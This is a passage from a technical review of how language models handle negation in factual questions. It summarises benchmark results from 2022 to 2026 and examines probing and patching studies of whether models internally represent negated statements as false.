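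The table gives the percentage of correct responses when the prompt included ten solved examples, five of them negative.

| Model | Yes/no: true statements | Yes/no: false statements | Sentences: true statements | Sentences: false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11 billion) | 85.4 | 80.8 | 97.6 | 28.2 |
| GPT-3 | 74.7 | 66.9 | 30.9 | 79.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 88.9 | 61.4 |
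| text-davinci-003 | 89.0 | 79.5 | 91.1 | 73.6 |
| ChatGPT | 81.5 | 85.7 | 90.4 | 78.4 |

Text-davinci-002 correctly rejected 84.7% of the false statements, but wrote a negated sentence for only 61.4% of them. For Flan-T5, the gap was more than 50 percentage points. GPT-3 was an exception because it added negations too often and so did badly on the true statements.

In this task the model fails to produce a "not", while in the earlier tests it ignored one in the prompt. The results still suggest that models can reject a false statement even if their training text seldom denies it, so rarity does not seem to prevent them from having the necessary information. However, all the models in the table except GPT-3 had also been trained on instructions. Chen and colleagues suspect that human feedback, which often includes corrections and refusals, helped the later models.

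The way a prompt raises the false possibility also matters. When Chen and colleagues replaced the keywords with a question, text-davinci-002 wrote correct negated sentences almost as reliably as it answered yes or no. They suggest that text contains many denials that follow a question, such as "No, lions do not live in the ocean". Without any solved examples in the prompt, 84.58% of the model's sentences began with "yes" or "no". With ten examples, fewer than 4% did, but the improvement remained, so the model didn't need to write "yes" or "no" first. The improvement fits the view that people deny things mainly when someone has raised them.

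When Chen and colleagues kept five affirmative examples in the prompt and increased the negative ones from five to fifteen, text-davinci-002 wrote more correct negated sentences without doing worse on true statements. They interpret this as overcoming a bias that comes from the rarity of negation in training text. That is possible, but examples in a prompt do not change what a model has learned, and the added ones may only have made it more likely to write "not".

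### Weak incentives and strong associations

One rival explanation, that attending to negation does little to improve next-word prediction, holds only if negated facts are rare, so it is the rarity hypothesis in another form. Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 90% after "A beagle is not a type of". If it ruled out "dog" and divided that 90% among the other words in proportion to their probabilities, each of them would become ten times as probable. Its loss on a true completion such as "cat" would then fall by ln 10, or about 2.3, which is a large improvement for a single word. The total improvement over the training text would therefore be small only if sentences that deny a fact are rare.

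A separate explanation would be that "not" is common but usually makes little difference to the next word. Ettinger argued for this in the case of BERT. A related pattern appears in datasets for training and testing models on particular tasks. In *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) checked by hand whether removing a negation would change the correct answer. Removing it would leave the answer unchanged for 97.7% of the negations in QNLI, a set of questions and possible answers, and for 45.1% of those in CommonsenseQA.

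RoBERTa did much worse on the negations that mattered. On QNLI, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that reflects both missed and false answers, was 0.67 on those cases and 0.92 on the rest. A model trained on such data could ignore most negations and lose little accuracy. But these datasets test how well a model chooses answers, so they do not show how often "not" helps to predict the next word in ordinary text.

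Training on more examples of negation does not always improve accuracy more. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) further trained models to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation. They used equal numbers of examples with single words such as "not", phrases such as "no longer", and prefixes or suffixes, as in "unable". On a test of questions about passages with negation, the accuracy of BERT-large rose from 46.8% to 48.3% with single words and to 50.1% with prefixes and suffixes. Combining all three kinds tripled the data, but accuracy reached only 48.6%. The differences are small and the test does not measure factual recall, but the results suggest that the kind of negation matters as well as the amount.

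Another possible explanation is that a strong association between subject and answer outweighs the negation. Chen and colleagues found evidence for this by counting how often the keywords for each statement occurred together in a sample of text. The three best models did worst on false statements when the keywords occurred together most often, but did best on true statements in that same group. For example, "worm" and "bird" often appear together, and models tended to write that worms can eat birds.

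If the rarity of specific denials were the main problem, one might expect the opposite, because a statement that worms do not eat birds has more chances to appear in text that often mentions the two together. The result is not conclusive, since Chen and colleagues did not count such denials and the most frequent group contained only 126 false statements. But it favours association as the explanation, as does the finding that current models repeat an answer more often when they are confident of it.

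But association alone does not explain the GPT-2 simulation. Increasing the share of negated sentences from 0.01% to 1% changed the models' behaviour, even though almost all the affirmative text remained and the associations it taught should have been about equally strong. The most plausible account combines the explanations. Associations make the original answer more likely, "not" makes it less likely, and the effect of "not" stays weak partly because useful negated examples are scarce. Zhou and colleagues' work on attention heads that favour the original answer supports the idea of two competing influences.

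Adding denials to the training data may not be enough. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) report in *Negation Neglect* that models trained further on documents that explicitly mark a claim as false came to treat the claim as true. But further training may work differently from pre-training, and the study tested how models learn from denials rather than how they answer negated questions.

A more direct test would be to pre-train two models on the same text, with true denials about some kinds of fact added for only one of them. If the model given the denials also handled "not" better for other kinds of fact, it would have learned a general rule from them. If it improved only on the facts whose denials were in its training text, it would have memorised them, as BERT did with the artificial corpus.

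## Current models on negated factual questions, 2023 to 2026

By 2023, post-training had turned base models into assistants that could follow instructions. Two studies from that year show that post-training also changed how models responded to negation, though not always for the better.

### Early instruction-tuned models

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, gave autoregressive models the 3,360 negated ConceptNet questions that Jang and colleagues had collected, each with a list of known wrong answers. For "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", the list includes "painkiller" and "drug". Their error measure takes the k words to which the model gives the highest probabilities, c₁ to cₖ, and calculates the share of that probability that falls on listed words:

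error = (sum of cᵢ over the listed words) / (sum of cᵢ over all k words).

If a model gave "drug" a probability of 30% and four acceptable words 5% each, its error would be 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

In the GPT-Neo family, error grew with model size. The error was 0.083 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, 0.172 for OpenAI's text-davinci-001 and 0.195 for text-davinci-003. Truong and colleagues concluded that larger models are less sensitive to negation. Larger models' greater knowledge could also explain the trend, because a model that has not learned what ibuprofen is would not favour "painkiller" with or without "not".

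The researchers then stated the fact first, as in "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of". This greatly increased the error. Replacing "expectorant" with a placeholder in both sentences increased it even more. The model then had no subject to recall facts about, so it must have copied "medicine" from the first sentence. A model can therefore repeat a false answer even when no stored fact competes with the negation.

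OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did much better than the earlier text-davinci-001 on entailment questions, which ask whether one sentence follows from another. On three sets with an added "not", it scored 64.0%, 54.8% and 76.7% accuracy, compared with 26.7%, 35.9% and 52.5% for the earlier model. Truong and colleagues credit instruction tuning, which is post-training on examples of instructions and good responses. But text-davinci-001, which they treat as a base model, had also received some post-training, and the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from instruction tuning. They also report that ChatGPT did well on difficult examples in a small trial, and caution that their findings may not hold for newer models.

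In *This is not a Dataset*, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) studied true/false judgements using 381,300 sentences they generated from WordNet, a database of word meanings and the relations between them. For example, WordNet records that a bill, in the sense of a beak, is part of a bird. They put this fact into an affirmative and a negated template, then replaced "bird" in both with a randomly selected distractor, "human body", which gave four kinds of sentence. The table shows the percentage of each kind that each of four models judged correctly.

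| Sentence | LLaMA 65B | T5-xxl | Flan-T5-xxl | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills are commonly part of birds (true) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 86.1 | 83.1 |
| Bills are never part of birds (false) | 3.1 | 2.8 | 96.1 | 85.1 |
| Bills are commonly part of human bodies (false) | 1.3 | 0.4 | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Bills are never part of human bodies (true) | 99.3 | 99.8 | 6.2 | 2.6 |

The base models LLaMA and T5 answered "True" to almost everything, including false sentences without a negation, so their errors are not evidence about how they handle "never". Flan-T5 (T5 after instruction tuning) and Vicuna (LLaMA trained further as a chat assistant) judged the affirmative sentences well but answered "False" to almost every negated one.

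Sentences about opposites confirm this. Flan-T5 correctly judged only 22 to 26% of true negated sentences such as "Expenditure and income are the same thing in no context". It correctly judged 98% of negated sentences about synonyms, because those are false. If the test had included only negations of true facts, Flan-T5's 96.1% accuracy would have suggested an excellent grasp of negation.

These assistants responded to negation, but they followed a wrong rule that made them reject both a false statement and its negation. The Qwen model that Li and colleagues tested in 2026 showed a milder form of this error.

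Further training could teach a model to handle particular phrasings of negation rather than negation in general. After García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Vicuna on affirmative sentences alone, it judged 95.7% of the affirmative test sentences correctly but only about 6% of the negated ones, as a model that ignored negation would. Training on both kinds raised accuracy to about 96% on each. But when the negated training sentences used only forms such as "is not", which negate the whole clause, accuracy on forms such as "in no context" was 34.6%. Nearly three quarters of the sentences come from a single pattern about synonyms, so the overall figures mostly reflect one relation.

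### Questions the model can answer without "not"

A model can get a negated question wrong because it mishandles "not" or because it has the underlying fact wrong. To separate the two, Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, asked each question in positive and negated form and looked for cases where the model answered the positive question correctly and gave the same answer to the negated one. They took their questions from TriviaQA, a quiz collection, and supplied a web text containing the answer. For example, they paired a text about Jimi Hendrix with the questions of who burned his guitar at a 1967 festival and who did not.

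On yes/no questions, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) answered 43% of the negated versions wrongly. In more than a quarter of those cases, it also got the positive version wrong, so those errors may have come from misreading the text rather than the negation.

Kim and colleagues divide the number of repeated correct answers by the total number of questions. This gives a model credit for failing the positive question, since it then has no correct answer to repeat. Dividing by the number of correctly answered positive questions avoids the problem. The table shows the resulting percentages, calculated from the published figures.

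| Format | ChatGPT | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 40.7 | 45.5 | 34.9 | 55.1 |
| Multiple choice | 38.0 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 35.1 |
| Fill in the blank | 57.0 | 56.6 | 50.7 | 59.6 |
| Free answer | 48.1 | 39.0 | 32.5 | 30.8 |

Kim and colleagues rank ChatGPT as the model least affected by negation on yes/no questions, with a score of 30.90% against 31.74% for Mistral. But ChatGPT answered only 75.8% of the positive versions correctly, while Mistral answered 91.0%. Among the positive questions each model answered correctly, ChatGPT repeated its answer on the negated version more often than Mistral did, which reverses their order.

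Larger models repeated their answers less. In the LLaMA 3.1 family, the paper's score fell in all four formats as size increased from 8 to 405 billion parameters, including by 37 points for multiple choice. On free answers, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 repeated 56.7% of its correct answers with 3 billion parameters and 41.6% with 72 billion. This trend is the opposite of what Truong and colleagues found, and knowledge cannot explain it because the calculation includes only questions the model had answered correctly.

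Kim and colleagues also found that the models repeated famous answers more often, measuring fame by Wikipedia page views. LLaMA 3.1's score differed by 31 points between the least and most viewed quarters of answers. The researchers suggest that models form shortcuts to well-known facts, which would fit the idea that strong associations outweigh the word "not".

Longer reasoning reduced the problem. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B further on 1,000 examples of long written reasoning. Among the questions it had answered correctly, it then repeated its answer in about 20% of cases, down from 53%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, repeated its answer in about 38% of cases, compared with 48% for ChatGPT. However, o1 did no better than the much smaller Mistral and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered without reasoning first.

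### Entailment in four languages

Using entailment questions, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) also found in *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* that larger models handle negation better. Each item has one premise and two hypotheses that differ only in whether the main verb is negated. The premise supports one hypothesis and contradicts the other, so a model should call exactly one true. The researchers made 2,600 such pairs from factual statements based on Wikipedia and 6,261 from image captions. They checked the English sentences by hand and translated them into Czech, German and Ukrainian.

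The study tested nine instruction-tuned models and measured how often each gave opposite verdicts on the two hypotheses. Random guessing would produce opposite verdicts half the time. The table shows the lowest and highest percentages for the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models across sets and languages.

| Model size | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small (3B and 1.5B) | 49–81 | 38–65 |
| Medium (8B and 7B) | 76–89 | 71–90 |
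| Large (70B and 72B) | 79–95 | 70–93 |

Most of the improvement came between the small and medium models. On one set, the largest Llama and Qwen models did slightly worse than the medium ones. In the third family, Mistral, the model with 22 billion parameters did worse than the one with 12 billion on several sets.

Vrabcová and colleagues present their results as a challenge to Truong and colleagues, who had found that model size hardly helped on entailment. But the small models in the earlier study were base models, while all nine that Vrabcová and colleagues tested had instruction tuning. Both results can be correct if size helps only once a model has learned to do the task. Vrabcová and colleagues also write in their abstract that handling negation depends on the language, but they report in the preprint's results section that the differences between languages were not statistically significant.

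### Eight models in 2026

Most of the models in these studies are now old. In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues published results for six models with public weights and two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They built their test from six existing benchmarks. PopQA has questions such as "What is the capital of India?", and RippleEdits has incomplete statements such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is". PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds require reasoning about invented people and places, and GQA and PTR have questions about images.

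A program generated up to four negated versions of each prompt, using "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". GPT-5.6 Luna then checked whether each version was grammatical, unambiguous and a negation of the whole original question. It rejected 17% of the 126,756 pairs, mostly those with "never", because "What is never the capital of India?" can seem to be about time. The researchers used about half of the remaining 105,048 pairs for the final evaluation.

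The table gives the answer-change rate, as a percentage, for the two factual benchmarks and averaged over all benchmarks. The rate counts only pairs in which the original answer was correct.

| Model | PopQA | RippleEdits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.8 | 14.1 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.1 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 44.8 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.4 | 52.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3 | 13.5 | 28.9 |
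| OLMo 3 7B | 56.2 | 32.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.3 | 43.6 | 48.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.3 | 51.0 | 60.3 |

The models repeated their original answer in 37.4% of cases for the largest Gemma model and up to 71.1% for Llama. On RippleEdits, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated a correct answer more than half the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 49% of cases. When models did change their answer, the new one was of the right kind in 87 to 98% of cases, such as one city in place of another.

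Llama and OLMo cannot process images, so their averages cover only four benchmarks and are not strictly comparable with the others. Llama has by far the lowest average, though it did slightly better on PopQA than the smallest Gemma model. The averages give each benchmark equal weight, although SynthWorlds has only 840 pairs and PopQA has 37,426. Every model changed its answer in less than 43% of the SynthWorlds cases, which lowers the averages. The separate figures for PopQA and RippleEdits are the best guide to how the models handle factual questions.

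Within the Gemma family, larger models again changed their answers more often on both factual benchmarks. This agrees with the 2025 results and shows no sign of the inverse scaling that researchers found in 2022. But size does not explain all the differences between models. The largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, changed its answer more often on PopQA than GPT-5.6 Luna did, although Luna answered more of the original questions correctly on average.

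GPT-5.6 Luna screened the questions, graded the answers and took the test itself. Its grading appears sound. Three of the researchers also graded a sample of Gemma 3 12B's answers, and their majority verdict on whether the model had repeated its answer matched Luna's in 100 of 102 cases.

More seriously, the paper does not state what instructions accompanied the questions or whether the two commercial models reasoned before answering. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this could greatly affect the repetition rate. Both developers also had more capable models by October 2026. The figures show that widely used models still repeat their answers, but not how the strongest models perform when given time to reason.

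### Confident answers and habitual answers

Yoon and colleagues found that the more confident a model was in its original answer, the less often it changed that answer when "not" was added to the question. Higher confidence should have the opposite effect, since a model that is certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain should also be certain that "Madrid" is wrong when asked which city is not the capital. They measured confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer. The pattern appeared in the average over the six models with public weights, but its strength varied by model, and not every model showed a steady decline in answer changes as confidence rose.

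Kim and colleagues observed a similar effect with well-known facts, which models are likely to be more confident about. Scores on NeQA fell because larger models had more correct answers to repeat, but here every original answer was correct, so confidence must be related to the rate of switching itself.

The second pattern is that a model often gives the same answer to negated questions of the same type. A model that usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of a country will be right for Spain but wrong for France. Yoon and colleagues identified the most frequent answer to negated questions of each type and checked whether it matched the answer to the original question. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 53.2% of cases when the two differed, but in only 34.2% when they matched. The rate was lower for matching answers in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark.

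Part of this difference may come from the method. The researchers identified habitual answers from the same outputs they used to measure repetition, so repeated answers counted towards both. Suppose "actor" and "singer" are equally common original answers, and a model repeats "actor" 80% of the time and "singer" 20%. The repetitions alone could make "actor" the model's most frequent negated answer, and it would then be labelled habitual because the model rarely changed it. Finding the habitual answers in one half of the questions and measuring repetition in the other would not fully solve this, because "actor" would be repeated often in both halves. A fairer test would count only negated answers to questions with a different original answer.

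Habit remains a plausible explanation, because the researchers found components inside Gemma that promote the same few candidate answers whatever the original answer is. But the size of the effect is uncertain. A habitual answer is also likely to be familiar, so the two patterns may overlap.

### Could the models be taking "not" for a slip?

People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?" Someone who saw this question without context might assume that "not" was a typo for "now" or was left in by mistake, and answer "Madrid" to be helpful. An assistant could do the same, in which case its answer of "Madrid" would reflect a guess about what the user wanted rather than a failure to process negation.

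Yoon and colleagues' benchmark does not exclude this explanation. Their screening instructions were not to reject a question "merely because it is unusual in ordinary conversation". They had people check the questions' grammar and meaning but not answer them, so nobody knows how often a person would say "Madrid". The effect of confidence could also fit this explanation, because the more obvious the answer to the original question is, the more reasonable it may seem that the user meant to ask it.

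Other evidence makes it unlikely that slips explain most of the failures. "By no means" is hard to type by accident, so if models repeated their answers only because they suspected a slip, they should do so much less often with "by no means" than with "not". Yoon and colleagues average their main results over the four forms of negation, so those results don't allow this comparison. But the wording clearly matters. For 150 of 400 sampled factual questions, Gemma 3 12B repeated its answer with some forms of negation and changed it with others.

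Multiple-choice questions are another useful check, since exams often ask which option is not correct. Kim and colleagues asked, "Which team did not win the first 'Super Bowl'?" The options included the Green Bay Packers, who won the game, and the Kansas City Chiefs, who lost it. ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose the Chiefs. LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B chose the Packers both with and without "not" in the question. Across all the multiple-choice questions, these two models repeated the original question's correct answer for the negated version in about 70% of cases, far more often than with free answers. If they had been treating "not" as the questioner's mistake, the more natural format should have reduced the repetition.

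Kim and colleagues argue that their reasoning results are also evidence against the idea that models treat "not" as a typing error. In one case, their retrained Qwen model wrote, "But wait, the question is asking which player was NOT sent off", and then named a different player. This shows that a model can take the negation literally when it reasons for longer, but it does not explain why the original model failed to do so when it answered immediately.

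Their examples of ChatGPT's errors are more informative. In one, ChatGPT was asked for a Swedish actress who didn't win an Oscar for *Murder on the Orient Express*. It first identified Ingrid Bergman as the winner, then noted that the question was about an actress who did not win, and then answered "Ingrid Bergman" anyway. It never suggested that the question contained a mistake. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, but here it looks more like confusion than a polite correction of the question.

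People can also usually judge whether odd negated sentences are true. Two native English speakers assessed 220 of García-Ferrero and colleagues' sentences. One considered only 20% of them plausible things to say and the other 46%, but their true/false judgements matched the intended ones in about 90% of cases. Unlike someone judging a statement, however, someone answering a strange question doesn't know that the wording is deliberate. A direct test would give people and models the same negated questions with and without a note that the "not" is intentional.

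### Why judging can be easier than answering

The same model can do well on negated entailment questions and badly on negated factual ones. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters gave opposite verdicts on 76 to 89% of the pairs from Vrabcová and colleagues. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer 43.3% of the time on PopQA and 13.5% on RippleEdits.

An entailment question supplies the relevant fact and the statement to judge, so the model only has to choose between "True" and "False", and negating the statement switches the correct label. To answer "What is not the capital of Spain?", the model has to recall the fact itself, avoid the answer that the rest of the question strongly suggests, and find another city. The logit shift rates of Zhou and colleagues suggest that negation may lower the score of "Madrid" too little to change the answer. The same model may still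 respond to "not" when it chooses between two labels.

Some high scores on judgement tests may also come from models rejecting negated sentences regardless of their truth. Flan-T5 rejected 96.1% of the false negated sentences, but it answered "False" to nearly all negated sentences, including true ones. This strategy is less effective on Vrabcová and colleagues' pairs, because a model that always rejected the negated hypothesis would give opposite verdicts only when it accepted the affirmative one.

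Judging is not easier for every model. Claude 3.5 Haiku repeated a correct answer in 55.1% of yes/no cases but 30.8% of free answers. The wording of the yes/no questions may be partly responsible, since it is stranger than that of any of the free-answer questions. Kim and colleagues put "not Beijing" in curly brackets, as in "Is {not Beijing} the capital of China?", to avoid the ambiguity of "Isn't Beijing the capital of China?"

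## What models represent about negated statements and what they answer

If a model calls "The city of Paris is not in France" true, it may not have represented the statement as false, or it may have done so but not used that information in its answer. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers examine the model's internal state as it processes the statement.

### Linear probes

A model computes a list of numbers for every token of its prompt at each layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates from one such list alone whether the statement in the prompt is true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* compares probing to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

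The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If h is the list of numbers, μ is its average over the training statements and w is the list of weights, the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(h − μ))).

Researchers fit the probe's weights to statements labelled true or false, then test the probe on other statements, leaving the language model unchanged. They usually use the model's activations at the final full stop, because these can contain information from the whole sentence.

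A probe learns whatever separates the true statements from the false ones in its training set, which may not be truth. The table shows this problem for statements about cities. The words in brackets show whether the city is in the country.

| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| True | The city of Paris is in France (yes) | The city of Paris is not in Australia (no) |
| False | The city of Paris is in Australia (no) | The city of Paris is not in France (yes) |

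In the affirmative column, the true statements are exactly those that pair a city with its own country. A probe that detected only this pairing would get every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reported that two early kinds of truth probe "fail to generalize in very basic ways", including on statements containing "not".

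### Separating truth from association

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied this failure with statements about large cities. They wrote one true and one false statement about the country each city is in. Each country appeared as often in the false statements as in the true ones, so a probe could not succeed by learning which countries usually appear in true statements. They then made a second set by adding "not" to the statements.

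Marks and Tegmark plotted the internal states of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B for a set of affirmative statements and a set of negated ones. True and false statements formed separate groups in both sets. In early layers, the direction from false to true in the negated set was opposite to that in the affirmative set. The two directions were at right angles further on and lined up in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like "close association" and that later layers represent a more general concept, such as truth.

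A simplified calculation shows why the directions would turn in this way. Suppose that true and false statements lie a distance T apart along a truth direction and a distance A apart along an association direction perpendicular to it. Going from a false affirmative statement to a true one increases both truth and association, a step of (T, A). For negated statements it increases truth but reduces association, a step of (T, −A). The dot product of the two steps is

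(T, A) · (T, −A) = T² − A².

If association affects the model's representations more strongly than truth does, the steps from false to true for affirmative and negated statements point in partly opposite directions, and a probe fitted to affirmative statements gets negated ones backwards. If the two effects are equally strong, the steps are at right angles and the probe performs at chance on negated statements. If truth has the stronger effect, the probe works on both kinds.

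Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation of this kind in 2024. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, describe it as a plane with two directions. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated. The other separates them correctly when they are affirmative but in reverse when they are negated. Poulis and colleagues call the second a polarity direction, but it cannot simply record whether a sentence contains "not", because that would not distinguish a true affirmative statement from a false one. For the city statements, it behaves like a measure of association.

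Bürger and colleagues had examined a single layer, so Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on affirmative city statements separated true from false almost perfectly among other affirmative ones. On negated statements, its AUC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means it almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, it began to rank them correctly.

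The strengths of the two directions changed to match. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes only a stage in the model's processing.

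The result also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, 2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four for Llama 3.1 8B and on all six for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. They infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success and used only one layer of each model. For Llama 3.1 8B, they used layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so a mixed result is unsurprising. The models might have ranked differently if other layers had been used.

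Bao and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the probes create the distinction themselves. Their probes had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals when applied to a Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, but all reached 1.0 with the trained weights.

### Training a probe on both kinds of statement

As a remedy, Marks and Tegmark trained the probes on affirmative and negated statements about cities together. Association then no longer predicts truth, because it correlates with truth in one half of the data and with falsehood in the other. This improved the probes' average accuracy on other sets of statements, mostly because they did better on negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

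Success on such a mixture is also better evidence about the model, because a linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined the fact with the negation. Suppose the model represented only the association between city and country, and whether the sentence contained "not". A linear probe could give these two features any weights, but the scores of the two true statements in the table would have the same total as those of the two false ones. The probe therefore could not put both true statements above a threshold and both false ones below it.

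Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes merely detected probable text. In LLaMA-2-70B, the probability of a city statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 in the affirmative set but −0.63 in the negated set. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigned "France" the highest probability of any country. They also trained probes to distinguish probable from improbable text on other subjects, and these did worse than chance on some sets where false statements were more probable. The truth probes did better, so they must have picked up something other than probability. A model can thus represent information about the truth of negated statements and still favour a false completion.

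### Probes and answers in the same models

Poulis and colleagues did not examine their models' answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probe results with answers in six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The study is mainly about whether models can recognise AI-written text, but it includes a test on Marks and Tegmark's negated city statements. The test used 748 pairs, each with a true and a false statement about the same city.

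Laubrock asked the models whether the statement was true or false. The answer score was the log probability of "True" minus the log probability of "False", averaged over both orders of the options. Base and post-trained versions received the same plain prompt, so prompt format cannot explain differences between them.

From these scores, Laubrock computed d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure of how well a judge separates two classes. The formula is

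d′ = √2 · z(AUC),

where z converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An AUC of 50% gives a d′ of 0, 76% gives 1 and 98% gives about 3. If the model tends to give false statements higher scores than true ones, d′ is negative. A perfect AUC would make d′ infinite, so Laubrock capped it, which limits d′ to 4.54 for 748 pairs.

The table shows d′ for the negated statements. The probes used the internal state at the end of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the layers. Supervised fine-tuning is the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. A dash means the developer released no version from that stage.

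| Model | Answers, base | Answers, fine-tuned | Answers, final | Probe, base | Probe, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

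The probes separated true from false perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models did not. The OLMo 2 base model gave the true statement a higher score than the false one in about 71% of comparisons, and Apertus did so in only about 27%. Both judged the affirmative city statements almost perfectly, so their difficulty came from the word "not" rather than from missing facts or an inability to follow the prompt.

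Both base models answered "False" to nearly every negated statement, which is right for half of them. The instruction-tuned Flan-T5 did the same in 2023. The negative d′ for Apertus means that it leaned further towards "True" for the false statements than for the true ones, not that most of its answers were wrong.

The Gemma results are less reliable. The two Gemma base models put only 18% and 25% of their probability on the words "True" and "False" for these statements, so the scores compare two answers that the models were unlikely to give. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already ordered the statements perfectly, so post-training could not improve the ordering. It made OLMo 3 slightly worse, although the final d′ of 3.80 still corresponds to an AUC above 99%.

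Post-training changed most models' answers only slightly on affirmative statements about a wider range of facts. For the OLMo 2 base model, d′ was 1.79 for the answers and 2.15 for the probe, so the answers already reflected most of what the probe could detect. Laubrock concludes that post-training improved answers that fell short of what the model represented, but did not help where the model lacked the facts.

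### What the perfect probes detected

The perfect probe scores do not establish Laubrock's interpretation that every model had combined the fact with the negation, because these probes were trained only on negated statements. A negated statement is true exactly when the city is not in the country. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting whether the city and country are associated and reversing the result, even if the model had not processed the negation.

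A second probe, trained on affirmative statements and tested on negated ones, suggests that this is a real possibility. In the base models, Laubrock's probe ranked the negated statements in the wrong order, with a d′ of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, it ranked them in the right order, with a d′ of +0.69 and +3.05 respectively. In terms of the simplified calculation, fine-tuning changed the dominant signal from association to truth. Laubrock does not report a probe trained on both kinds of statement, which would show whether the two base models also had a weaker representation of truth.

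Laubrock suggests that the base models' answers followed the association between city and country. This fits Apertus, whose answers and affirmative-trained probe were both in the wrong order. It fits OLMo 2 less well, because its answers had a d′ of 0.80 while the probe had −1.28, so association cannot have been the only influence on its answers. The base models' answers were worse when the prompt gave the statement before the question, with a d′ of −0.14 for OLMo 2 and −2.13 for Apertus. Laubrock did not test whether the answers followed the probe's scores statement by statement.

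### Where fine-tuning repaired the answers

A fine-tuned model has the same structure as its base model and starts from the same weights, so researchers can combine parts of both. Laubrock first joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other, a method called model stitching. OLMo 2 and Apertus each have 32 layers.

Apertus still judged 300 pairs of negated statements perfectly when its first 8 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one. With 12 base layers, d′ fell to 1.33, and with 16 it fell to −0.94, about the level of the base model. In OLMo 2, the improvement from fine-tuning also remained intact with 8 base layers and disappeared with 16. In both models, the improvement therefore depended mainly on the weights of layers 9 to 16, in the middle of the network, rather than on the last layers, which produce the answer.

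Laubrock then used activation patching to find where in the prompt the repair appeared. This method runs one version of the model but replaces its internal states at chosen tokens with those of the other version. The tokens after the statement contained the instruction to answer with one word and the cue "Answer:". Replacing the base model's states at these tokens at layer 16 was enough for a full repair. It raised d′ from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus, where 4.15 is the maximum for 300 pairs.

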